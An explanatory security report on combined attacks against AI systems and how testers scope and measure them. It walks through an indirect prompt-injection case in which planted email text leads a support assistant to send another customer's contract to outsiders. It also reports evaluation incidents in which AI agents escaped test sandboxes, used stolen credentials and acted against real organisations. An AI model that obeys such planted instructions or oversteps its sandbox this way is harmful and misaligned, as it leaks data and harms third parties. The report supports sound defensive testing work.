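# Combined attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and how they are used to find data leaks

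## Combined attacks and the three security goals

A combined attack, or blended attack, on an AI system joins two or more attacks so that one makes another possible or more effective. Security testers simulate these attacks to learn whether an application can leak data, drop its safeguards or let an attacker copy its model.

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. The company has fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on past support conversations. The assistant reads incoming email, retrieves relevant company documents, and can send email. An attacker sends what looks like a routine billing complaint, but further down tells the model to find another customer's contract and email a copy to an outside address. If the model treats that text as instructions, the assistant retrieves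 the contract and sends it.

Two attacks happened here. The planted sentences changed the assistant's behavior, and the outgoing email broke the confidentiality of the contract. The attacker had no password for the document store or the mail account, so the theft depended on the planted text. That text would have achieved little if the assistant had no documents to fetch and no way to send anything.

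### What the three goals protect

Security specialists describe the damage from such an attack in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, together called the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can access it. Integrity means that data stay as their owners left them and that a system does the job its operators gave it. Availability means that legitimate users get timely and reliable service.

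The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises its catalogue of attacks on machine learning around the same goals. The catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "privacy" where most security specialists use "confidentiality". The term covers the secrecy of both the model and the data used to build it or passed through it.

Of the three goals, confidentiality covers the most in the support assistant. The training data include old conversations with customers' names in them. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned, cost money to produce, and a competitor who obtained them could run the same model. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, may contain business rules. Confidentiality also covers the documents the assistant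 retrieves, any memory it keeps of earlier conversations, the messages customers type, and the access keys for its tools.

Attacks on integrity target many of the same parts of the system. Someone who alters the training data can make the model give wrong answers months later. A doctored document in the company's store misleads everyone whose question retrieves it, and a false note in the assistant's memory affects later conversations. Misused tools can cause harm outside the conversation, for example by sending an email the company never meant to send. Customers also rely on the assistant's answers, so an attacker who controls those answers can exploit their trust.

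Availability requires that answers arrive, the document search works and the mail tool responds. It also covers running cost. Operators often pay for a language model by the amount of text it processes, so an attacker who makes every answer ten times longer can run up a large bill while the service stays online. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, counts such waste as a threat to availability, alongside outages and useless answers.

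### From computer worms to language models

The word "blended" comes from an older branch of computer security, where a blended threat usually means malicious software that combines attacks on several different vulnerabilities. The worm Nimda, which spread across the internet in September 2001, is a standard example. It travelled through email, shared network folders and infected web pages, and it also entered web servers through back doors left by earlier worms. That last route is the most relevant here because it relied on an earlier attack. Eric Chien and Péter Ször used the phrase "blended attacks" in the title of a 2002 paper on the exploits and buffer overflows found in computer viruses. Emergency planners later extended "blended threat" to any danger that crosses between the physical and the digital, such as a cyberattack that delays treatment in a hospital, but this report does not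 use the term in that wider sense.

AI security has no settled term for combined attacks. Some papers use "attack compositions", while others use "hybrid threats" for planted instructions mixed with older attacks on websites, or borrow the military phrase "kill chain" for the ordered steps from first entry to final damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks", in which an attacker instructs a model to obtain information about its user and then leak it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), has no special name for combinations, but its chart marks which kinds of damage can enable a further attack.

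In this report, a blended attack is two or more attacks combined so that one enables or strengthens another. The main attack achieves the attacker's goal, and the support attack makes the main attack possible or more effective. In the contract theft, planting the instructions is the support attack and removing the contract is the main attack. This kind of removal is called exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it.

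A blended attack differs from attacks that merely run at the same time because one part depends on another. A tester can check for this dependence by removing the support attack and trying again. Suppose one person floods the assistant with enormous questions while another tries to work out whether a former customer's conversation was in the training data. If the second person would have done equally well without the flood, these are two separate incidents, even if both people work for the same employer. They become a blended attack if the flood pushes the assistant onto a simpler backup system that lacks the usual filter on answers, and the missing filter helps the second person. Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend switching to simpler processing as a defence against overload. This is sensible, but a tester would want to know which protections stay on after the switch.

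A single attack with several consequences is not a combined attack. Malicious code in a model file that takes over the host computer may expose data, corrupt them and stop the service, but the attacker has taken only one step. The classification is less clear when an injected instruction sends a model to a second web page that holds more instructions, since one could reasonably call this two attacks or one attack in two parts. For testing, the label matters less than whether the tester can switch off each step separately and measure the difference.

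### The basic attacks

Prompt injection puts an attacker's instructions into the text a model reads. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive in a document, email or web page, and the user is often the victim.

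A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Some jailbreaks exploit a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover.

Poisoning alters training data, model weights or stored documents so that a system later misbehaves. It may make answers worse in general or affect only the answers to certain questions. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input, which makes it hard to find by ordinary testing.

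There are two kinds of extraction. Training-data extraction recovers passages of training data from a model's output. This works because models memorise some of what they train on. Model extraction copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it, and usually produces a model that performs much like the original rather than an exact duplicate.

Inference attacks reveal facts about the training data rather than the data itself. The best known is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in a model's training data. That can be damaging on its own. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals something about that person's finances.

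These five attacks combine easily partly because they do different things. Prompt injection, jailbreaking and poisoning change how a system behaves, while extraction and inference get information out of it. In an attack aimed at data, the first three would probably support the other two, though the roles can reverse. An attacker who has extracted a model can study the copy at leisure and design better attacks on the original, which is why Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction as often a step towards other attacks.

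### Eleven attack types and what they damage

The fullest published mapping of attacks to the three security goals is Japanese work by Kiribuchi and colleagues. They reviewed earlier taxonomies and recent conference papers, grouped the attacks into eleven types by technical method, and linked each type to the damage that researchers have shown or described. The table below arranges the results by security goal.

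| Attack type | What the attacker does | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Queries a model many times to learn its structure, parameters or behaviour | Model leaks | – | – |
| Training-data information gathering | Infers or recovers training data from a model's outputs or internals | Training data leak | – | – |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model or with the program that trains it | Training data leak | Explanations of decisions mislead | Computation goes to waste |
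| Data poisoning | Plants malicious examples in the training data | Training data leak | Model malfunctions | – |
| Evasion | Alters an input slightly so that the model misjudges it | – | Model malfunctions; explanations mislead | – |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that need unusual amounts of computation | – | – | Computation goes to waste |
| Prompt stealing | Works back from a generated output, usually an image, to the prompt behind it | User's input leaks | – | – |
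| Prompt injection | Gets instructions into the text the model reads | Application details, user input and internal data leak; takeover | Safeguards fail; internal data change; takeover | Internal data disappear; takeover |
| Code injection | Hides a program in a model file, to run when someone loads it | Takeover | Takeover | Takeover |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further to undo its safety training or revive suppressed data | Training data leak | Safeguards fail | – |
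| Rowhammer | Flips bits in memory chips by accessing neighbouring rows over and over | Model leaks | Model malfunctions | – |

"Takeover" refers to what the guide calls system compromise, which is full or partial control of the system. It can harm all three goals and enable conventional cyberattacks. Corruption of internal data is listed under two goals because the guide's description covers both alteration and deletion.

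Six of the eleven attack types compromise more than one security goal, and three of them (model poisoning, prompt injection and code injection) compromise all three. A tester who assigns each type to a single goal will therefore miss some of the damage those six can do.

Some attacks on confidentiality are missing from the guide's short lookup table, which gives possible causes for each kind of damage. Under leaks of training data, the table lists only information-gathering attacks. Model poisoning, data poisoning and adversarial fine-tuning appear as causes of the same leak only in the guide's longer summary of the literature. Someone who planned a test from the short table would miss all three, and two of them are plainly combinations. To cause a leak through data poisoning, according to the longer summary, the attacker must both insert training examples and send the model a great many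 queries. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training program so that the model memorises far more than it should, and the leak follows when the model is in use. Adversarial fine-tuning works in a similar way, since a small set of well-chosen examples can make a model much more likely to reveal private data that it learned earlier.

The evidence for these entries is uneven. The fine-tuning result comes from language models. The two poisoning results come from image classifiers, tabular data and fairly simple text classifiers, so they show that the combination can work, but not how well it would work on the support assistant. Kiribuchi and colleagues warn that an attack may also work on systems other than those on which researchers have demonstrated it.

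The guide also assumes that ordinary protections, such as those against unauthorised network access, are already in place, and it leaves out attacks that exploit standard software weaknesses, such as a break-in to steal a model. That boundary is reasonable for a catalogue of AI-specific attacks, but it suits combined attacks less well, because the support attack may well start from a stolen password or an unpatched server. A test plan taken straight from the eleven rows would omit those starting points.

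### Where jailbreaking belongs

Jailbreaking is hard to classify as an attack on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a customer persuades the support assistant to write something its developers told it to refuse. The assistant may not have leaked any secrets, the service is still running, and nobody has changed the weights or the documents. Security researchers have dealt with this case in different ways.

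In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement to availability, integrity and privacy. This category covers attackers who deliberately get around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. They group many harms under it because the restrictions differ from model to model, while the techniques for defeating them are largely the same. The classification of a jailbreak depends on who is attacking whom. A jailbreak by the system's own user, against the owner's restrictions, falls under misuse. The taxonomy also lists jailbreaking under integrity, as a technique for indirect prompt injection, where an outsider replaces the system prompt with their own instructions to turn the system against its user.

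Moia and colleagues treat misuse as part of integrity rather than as an extra category. They acknowledge that a jailbreak may leave the model file unchanged, and that an altered file would be the clearest sign of an integrity violation. But they argue that a successful jailbreak breaks the safeguards and makes the model behave unpredictably, in ways its developers did not program.

This argument has some merit, because operators care when a system's behaviour changes, even if its files do not. But it would make nearly every successful attack on a language model a violation of integrity, since an assistant that mails a contract to a stranger is also behaving in a way its developers did not program. The review's list of 52 threats shows this effect. It assigns 28 to integrity, 17 to confidentiality and 7 to availability, and 20 of the 28 integrity threats are ways of getting past a model's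 safeguards or manipulating its behaviour.

Kiribuchi and colleagues instead treat "jailbreak" as a result and "prompt injection" as the mechanism that produces it, so they do not list jailbreaking as an attack. They list it under integrity as a kind of damage, called safeguard bypass. This makes it easier to see other routes to the same result, especially adversarial fine-tuning. They report that the NIST taxonomy does not cover that attack, which is slightly unfair. The NIST index has no entry for it, but Vassilev and colleagues describe fine-tuning attacks that remove a model's refusals and classify them under misuse. The drawback of the Japanese approach is that it blurs the difference between a customer who types a jailbreak and an outsider who hides one in an email. Those two cases have different victims and need different defences.

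How misuse is categorised affects what a test covers. Suppose the company orders a test of its assistant "against the CIA triad". Testers who follow the NIST categories could take that to exclude misuse, and never check whether a customer can persuade the assistant to break its rules. Or the company might give misuse to a separate safety team, which looks for offensive or dangerous answers and stops once it gets one. Neither arrangement is likely to catch a customer who uses a jailbreak to make the model repeat names and addresses from the old support conversations, because one team handles jailbreaks and the other handles leaks. A separate misuse category does have the advantage of keeping bad scores for refusals distinct from bad scores for corrupted answers.

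If misuse is classed under integrity, the same order includes jailbreaks automatically. The weak point is then that the review gives each threat only one letter. Moia and colleagues say the letter stands for the main type of damage, which keeps the table readable, but a combined attack does more than one type. Their list gives multi-stage exploits the letter for integrity, whatever the last stage does. A tester who chose cases by letter could fill the integrity quota with attempts to make the assistant say something rude and never check whether the same jailbreaks give access to the training data. The contract theft by email is also hard to classify with one letter. If it is classed under confidentiality, the results will record a leaked document but may omit that the assistant acts on instructions from strangers. Classing it under integrity would leave the leak out of the confidentiality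 figures.

The Japanese guide encourages planning by damage, which handles this better because the tester starts with the outcome to rule out and looks for every attack that could cause it. For an assistant with a fine-tuned model, that search should include the fine-tuning process, which a team thinking only of prompts would probably skip. However, this method works only as well as the lookup table it relies on, and that table has a gap under training-data leaks, where combined attacks are most relevant.

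It seems best to label each step of a combined attack rather than the attack as a whole. For the leaked names and addresses, the tester would record that a customer supplied the input, that the jailbreak defeated a safeguard (integrity, or misuse in the NIST categories), and that the model reproduced training data (confidentiality). The tester should also record whether the same request fails without the jailbreak, to show whether the leak depends on the jailbreak.

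## Deciding what a test covers

Testers can record a step of a combined attack only if their plan includes it. So before anyone sends the support assistant a hostile email, the company and its testers agree on what they want to protect, who might attack it, how the attacker would get in, what would count as a successful attack, and what the testers must leave alone.

### What there is to lose

Planning starts with an inventory of the system, which *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) calls an AI bill of materials. It lists the data sources, the training data, the models with their versions and settings, the environments they run in, and the applications that connect to them. The inventory can reveal problems before any attack takes place, such as training data from a supplier nobody has checked.

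For each item, the company then writes down what it would mean to lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the support assistant, the result might look like this:

| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past support conversations used for fine-tuning | Customers' names and complaints turn up in answers | Planted examples change what the model learns | The company cannot retrain the model |
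| Fine-tuned model | A competitor runs a copy | The model gives wrong answers, or misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger | The assistant stops answering |
| System prompt | Business rules, such as refund limits, become public | An outsider's instructions override the company's | The assistant runs without its rules |
| Company documents and the search index | One customer reads another's contract | A false policy misleads everyone whose question retrieves it | The assistant guesses instead of looking things up |
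| Incoming emails and chats | A stranger reads a customer's complaint | Someone changes a request or adds instructions to it | Complaints go unanswered |
| Mail tool | Internal documents leave by email | The company sends messages it never meant to send | Replies do not go out |
| Access keys and the account that pays for the model | An outsider holds a working key | An outsider changes the account's settings | The credit runs out and the service stops |

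Filling in every cell is tedious, but it brings up losses that a team might otherwise overlook. Most people would think of a leaked contract, but fewer would think of an assistant that keeps answering after it loses its connection to the documents. The company also has to decide which losses matter most, because a published refund limit is embarrassing while a published contract may lead to a lawsuit. Testers often express that ranking as severity scores.

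A loss in one column of the table can cause a loss in another. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a paid service, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reports that they used up a substantial amount of credit, but believes they saw no sensitive information. In the table, that attack would start in the confidentiality column of the last row and end in the availability column. A tester who worked down one column at a time might check that keys are secret and that the service copes with heavy traffic, but not how much someone could spend with a stolen key.

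### The attacker's access and knowledge

The weakest attacker the company needs to consider has only an email address. A customer with a login can hold a long conversation with the assistant and adjust each message based on the last answer. An employee can edit the documents that the assistant retrieves. A contractor who prepares the fine-tuning data can plant examples in it, and someone with a stolen database password can read the search index without going through the assistant.

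The plan should name the attackers it includes, and testers should keep to the access those attackers would have. *AI security testing* is a chapter of the AI Exchange, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common flaws in web software. It advises testers to plant documents by a route open to a real attacker, such as a wiki edit, a comment on a support ticket or an upload to a shared drive. A tester who pastes the hostile text straight into the model's prompt skips every stage that might have stopped it. The chapter also recommends planting text in documents that should rank low in a search, since search systems sometimes return unexpected passages.

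The people planning a test decide separately how much the testers will know about the system. In a black-box test, the testers know only what an outsider could learn by using the system. In a white-box test, they have everything, including the model's weights and the system prompt. A grey-box test falls in between, and might give them the system prompt and a list of the tools but not the weights.

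A company has good reason to tell testers more than a real attacker would know. Testers may have two weeks, while an attacker can take months, and the assistant may reveal a system prompt that the company relies on keeping secret. OWASP likewise tells testers to assume that attackers already know the published attack inputs. However, a successful white-box attack, which uses inside information, does not show that an outsider could do the same. Testers can address this by repeating the attack without that information. If it still works, the company cannot rely on secrecy to prevent it.

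### An attack tree that crosses two goals

The next step is to connect each attacker to the assets they might reach. Testers often draw this as an attack tree, which puts the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. Some steps are all necessary, while others are alternatives. Here is a tree for the contract theft:

**Goal: an outsider receives another customer's contract (confidentiality). All four steps must succeed.**

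1. The attacker's text reaches the model. Either route is enough:
   - The attacker sends it in an email.
   - The attacker gets it into a document that the assistant retrieves.
2. The model treats the text as instructions (integrity).
3. The search gives the model a contract that the attacker has no right to see (confidentiality).
4. The contract leaves the company (confidentiality). Either route is enough:
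   - The assistant includes it in a reply to the attacker.
   - The assistant sends it to a different outside address.

Suppose the company tests the three goals separately. Customers can also chat with the assistant after signing in, and the search then runs with that customer's permissions. But the developers decided not to tie incoming emails to customer accounts, because anyone can forge a sender's address. The program that handles these emails searches with a staff account that can read every contract.

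To test confidentiality, a tester signs in as one customer and asks for another's contract. The search returns nothing, so the assistant passes. A more careful tester also queries the search directly under several accounts and compares the results with the permissions on the original documents. The assistant passes this test too, because staff are allowed to read contracts.

To test integrity, the tester plants an instruction in an email telling the assistant to add a silly sentence to its reply. The assistant occasionally obeys, but only the person who asked for the reply sees the sentence, so the tester records a minor fault. In the availability test, the assistant handles a busy day's traffic.

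The tests find one minor fault, but the company's assistant will still email contracts to strangers. The tests were correct, and the permissions worked as the developers intended. The leak arises because an outsider can direct a program that has a staff member's permissions. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. To find the leak, a tester has to send the planted instruction by email and word it as a request for a contract.

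A broad scan for weaknesses has the same limitation. Harguess and Ward call such a vulnerability assessment a useful foundation for further testing, but say it does not reveal how attackers might exploit several problems together. A penetration test goes further because the testers attack the system, but it often covers only selected components. If the company orders a penetration test of the chat window alone, nobody will try the path through email. A red-team exercise is the best match for an attack tree because the testers imitate a real attacker from first entry to final damage. OWASP similarly recommends giving testers a goal, such as extracting data, and letting them pursue it by several paths and over several sessions.

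An attack tree contains only the paths somebody thought of, so testers should leave some time for attacks outside it. They should also record the parts they did not test. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings to report, so that nobody mistakes an untested route for a safe one.

### What counts as success and when to stop

For the contract theft, the testers could define success as the text of the contract arriving in an outside mailbox they control. A confirmation from the assistant that it sent the contract would not count, because models sometimes generate confirmations of actions they never took. A draft that the mail tool blocks would not count either, although the testers should note how far it got. If they put a unique made-up secret, or canary, in the contract, they can recognise the text when it arrives.

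The assistant can pass a test even if an attack succeeds. Under OWASP's criterion, it fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. An alarm followed by a quick response can turn a fail into a pass. The decision is partly a business judgement, and the company should settle as much of it as possible before the results arrive. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever the testers find.

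OWASP advises testers to set aside any inputs whose risk the company would accept before they run a prompt injection test. This is risky for combined attacks. Testers could easily set aside the instruction to add a silly sentence because it does no harm by itself, even though it shows that the assistant follows instructions from strangers, which makes the theft possible. Before dropping an input, testers should check whether it appears anywhere in the attack tree.

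The plan also needs to set how many times each attack is tried, because a language model can respond differently to the same message. If an attack works on average once in 100 independent attempts, 100 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. Reaching 95 percent takes about 300. An attacker can send 300 emails for almost nothing, so five failed attempts are little evidence that the attack won't work. After one attempt succeeds, it is usually worth finishing the planned number to learn how often the attack works.

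### The model alone or the whole application

Testing the model alone is much easier. The tester sends prompts straight to it, with no document search, mail tool or outside filters, and can try thousands in an afternoon. This suits questions about the model itself, such as whether it has memorised customers' names or how easily prompts can get past its refusals. The results also help the company compare models before choosing one.

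Tests of the model alone are a poor guide to what the finished assistant will do. They can overstate the risk, because a filter may catch an attack that works on the bare model. They can also understate it, because a planted instruction that only changes a sentence in the bare model's answer can make the model send a contract to a stranger once it has a mail tool. A test of the model would also miss the staff account in the example above, because the permissions belong to the application.

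OWASP recommends sending attacks through the application's normal interface, so that they go through the same filters as real messages. The versions, prompts, tools and permissions should also match those in production. Such a test shows whether an attack works, but if the attack fails, the testers may not know why. Perhaps the model ignored the instruction, or the search happened to return the wrong document. The company needs to know which, because it may soon replace the model.

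For this reason, OWASP also has tests for the separate parts of an application. After planting a document, the tester checks that the search returns it before looking at what the model does with it. The tester also queries the search index under different users' accounts. If the search returns a document that a user has no right to see, the test fails even if the model does not repeat the contents. To test tools, the tester bypasses the model and sends requests directly to the layer that checks permissions. A system prompt telling the assistant never to email contracts would not help the application pass this test, since nothing enforces that instruction.

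The support assistant needs both kinds of test. The testers could run the whole path first to see whether a contract leaks, then test each step separately to find where the company could stop the leak.

### AI security testing and ordinary penetration testing

OWASP describes three strategies for testing an AI system's security. Conventional security testing, or penetration testing, looks for ordinary software flaws. Model performance validation compares the model's answers with a set of expected ones, which can show that someone has permanently altered the model through poisoning. AI security testing simulates attacks to see whether the model can withstand them.

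The chapter covers AI security testing but not conventional penetration testing, because many guides to that already exist. For text-generating systems, the main threats it lists are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data, and unsafe handling of the model's output by other software. For systems that can use tools, it adds threats such as unauthorised tool use and poisoning of stored memory.

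If a company gave each kind of test to a separate team, both teams could miss an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with a planted instruction. OWASP's advice on assistants that act through tools largely avoids this problem by recommending that the two kinds of testing be combined, and it says that teams need experts in both machine learning and offensive security. Its plan for penetration tests of these systems covers the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents. So although the chapter formally excludes ordinary penetration testing, anyone who uses its methods to test the support assistant will do some.

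### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The law also helps set the scope for some systems. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, protective measures must, where appropriate, cover data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backup plans to achieve this.

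The article covers all three security goals, though it gives availability less attention than the others. It does not name prompt injection, but the contract theft seems to qualify as an unauthorised change to how the system is used. The article also does not prescribe a particular test or mention combined attacks, so a company that tested each listed attack separately would repeat the mistake of the three-goal checklist.

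According to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written while the Act was still a proposal, the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system. A model is an essential component of such a system but not a system by itself. This favours testing the whole application.

These rules were due to apply to one group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the date. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III fields. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market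 before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

An ordinary customer-support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but it could if a bank let it assess customers' credit. A company planning such a use has reason to test against Article 15 well before the deadline, because some likely fixes, such as retraining the model, take time.

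### Rules of engagement

Written rules define what the testers may do, where they may do it and who can stop them. Harguess and Ward recommend agreeing on these limits in advance so that the test does not corrupt the live model or expose users' data. Testers usually work on a staging system, a copy kept separate from the one customers use.

The copy should contain invented customers, contracts and complaints, so that a successful attack leaks no real data. The fine-tuned model is harder to replace because its weights may contain real conversations. The company could train a second model on invented conversations, but the second model may memorise more or less than the original. If the testers need the original, the company should limit who can see its answers and decide beforehand how to store and delete them.

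A copy can also give misleading results if it differs from the live system. Developers often simplify permissions on a test system, for instance by giving every program the same account. That could hide the problem with the staff account, or create a problem that customers would never face. The copy should therefore have the same permissions as the live system, though its data should be invented.

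Testers need to check that a test environment is isolated, even if they have been assured that it is. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

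The models were supposed to break into fictional networks and find a hidden piece of information. In one incident, they reached an organisation's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software from a model ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to gain further access. In the third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic published its account, it had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

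Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation company, these tests were accidentally connected to the internet, while the prompt told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. The prompt also set no limits on where they could look. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In most of the runs, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

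Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Both explanations support closing the connection, since a reckless model can do less damage without it.

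The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which staff found while gathering records for an outside review. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. These are the company's own findings, but the missed case suggests that checking records afterwards may not be a reliable way to show that a test stayed within its limits.

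Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and verify the block before every evaluation. The prompt must list the permitted targets and actions and state the limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because a statement that there is no internet would be false if the connection turned out to be open. Testers should also confirm that the task is possible, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another one.

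These rules also apply to the support assistant, especially if the testers use AI agents to attack it. The test copy's mail tool should deliver only to mailboxes that the testers own. Before they start, the testers should try to send a message to a mailbox they don't own and confirm that it does not arrive. They should also check that the made-up contract is in the document store.

The company also cannot authorize the test alone. It may own the assistant but rent the model, the mail service and the servers from other firms, each of which may restrict security testing. The testers need written permission from any firm whose systems they will attack. Customers' mailboxes and other people's websites should be off limits.

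AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how a test can affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, giving them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. GitHub, which hosts such projects, confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

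Spending limits matter most when a test includes attacks that make the model do extra work, but even a normal test with thousands of attempts can become expensive. The testers should have their own API key with a fixed cap, separate from the live assistant's key, so that a runaway test cannot use up the credit that pays for real customers' answers. The cap also limits the damage if someone steals the key, as happened to METR. Anthropic tells its testers to keep keys outside the environment where the model runs.

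The last rule is that the plan should name someone who can end the test at any hour, and give that person a way to shut down the agents and cancel their keys. It should also list the events that require a stop, such as real customer data appearing in an answer, traffic to an unapproved address, or a slowdown in the live service. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the institute is now adding real-time monitoring of each evaluation that can block actions outside the agreed scope.

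After stopping a test, the testers keep the logs, tell anyone affected and remove what they planted. For the support assistant, deleting a hostile document from the company's store may not be enough, because the search index or a cache can still contain a copy. The testers should search for the document's text again before they hand the system back.

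## Attacks that make other attacks stronger

Testers can measure how much a main attack depends on its support attack by comparing how often the main attack succeeds with and without that support:

Gain = P(main attack succeeds, given the support attack) − P(main attack succeeds alone)

Suppose testers make 100 attempts to get invented customers' phone numbers out of the support assistant, and two succeed. They then poison the fine-tuning data, retrain the model and make another 100 attempts, and 30 succeed. The success rate has risen from 2 percent to 30 percent, a gain of 28 percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio instead, which here is 15. A ratio can make a small effect look large, since a rise from 0.1 percent to 1.5 percent gives the same ratio.

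"Given the support attack" means that the attacker carried it out, whether or not it worked. Testers who counted only the runs in which the poisoning worked would overstate what an attacker could expect. The gain can also be negative, because a support attack sometimes disrupts something the main attack relies on.

Comparing the main attack with and without a support attack is fair only if the attacker has the same resources in both cases. Someone who can read the model's weights will probably do better than someone who can only chat with it, whether or not they use a support attack. If the support attack uses 1,000 queries, an attacker who doesn't use it should get 1,000 more queries for the main attack. The attacker should also have the same auxiliary data in both cases. This is data they already have that resembles the training data, such as old support emails.

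### Four combinations tested on image classifiers

*Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures such gains on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. It studies four attacks on trained models: membership inference, adversarial examples (the slightly altered inputs used in evasion attacks), attribute inference and property inference. Attribute inference uncovers a trait of one record that the model was not built to report, such as a person's ethnicity from a model that predicts eye colour. Property inference uncovers a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of women in it.

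A support attack can improve the attacker's tools before the main attack begins (the preparation stage), supply extra information while it runs (the execution stage), or correct its results afterwards (the evaluation stage). The table gives the accuracy, or share of correct guesses, of each combination against ResNet18, a common image-recognition network. The network was trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs.

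| Stage | Main attack | Support attack | Main attack alone | Combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Attribute inference | Property inference | 0.500 | 0.894 | 0.394 |
| Execution | Membership inference | Adversarial examples | 0.664 | 0.851 | 0.187 |
| Execution | Property inference | Adversarial examples | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.070 |
| Evaluation | Membership inference | Property inference | 0.631 | 0.669 | 0.038 |

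Membership inference has two starting scores because the attackers had different auxiliary data. The attacker who scored 0.664 had pictures similar to the training data, and the one who scored 0.631 had some of the actual training pictures.

The gain for attribute inference is less impressive than it looks. The attacker trains a small classifier to tell whether a picture shows an animal, using the numbers that represent the picture inside the model. The classifier can make mistakes if the attacker's auxiliary pictures contain a poor mix of animals and other things. Property inference estimates the mix in the model's training data, and the attacker uses this estimate to assemble a balanced auxiliary set.

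Without this help, the attack did no better than chance. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is exactly what a classifier would get by giving the same answer for every picture. On two other networks trained on the same photographs, attribute inference worked well alone, and the support attack raised its accuracy only from 0.911 to 0.929 and from 0.905 to 0.921. In a later test in the same paper, the baseline for the second of these networks is 0.500 instead of 0.905. Attribute inference alone seems either to work well or to fail completely, so a tester who ran it once could find that the support attack raises accuracy by about 0.4 or hardly at all.

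Adversarial examples help membership inference because training tends to make a model more confident about the pictures it trained on. An attacker therefore usually has to change those pictures more before the model puts them in a different category. Liu and colleagues add noise to a picture until the model's answer changes, then measure how far the altered picture is from the original. A large distance suggests that the picture was in the training data. They feed this distance and the model's confidence scores into a second model that guesses membership.

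Accuracy can understate the improvement, because an attacker benefits most from guesses that are almost certainly right. In a test on photographs of places, Liu and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 non-members. Under that limit, membership inference alone found 0.1 percent of the members, and the combined attack found 49 percent. The attacker in this test could read the model's weights and already had part of the training data.

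The comparison favours the combined attack in one respect, because it allows that attack more queries. Membership inference alone needs one answer from the model for each picture. In the combined attack, an attacker who cannot see inside the model has to send many altered versions of each picture to find the point where the answer changes. An attacker who paid for each query, or could send only a limited number, might not get the same benefit.

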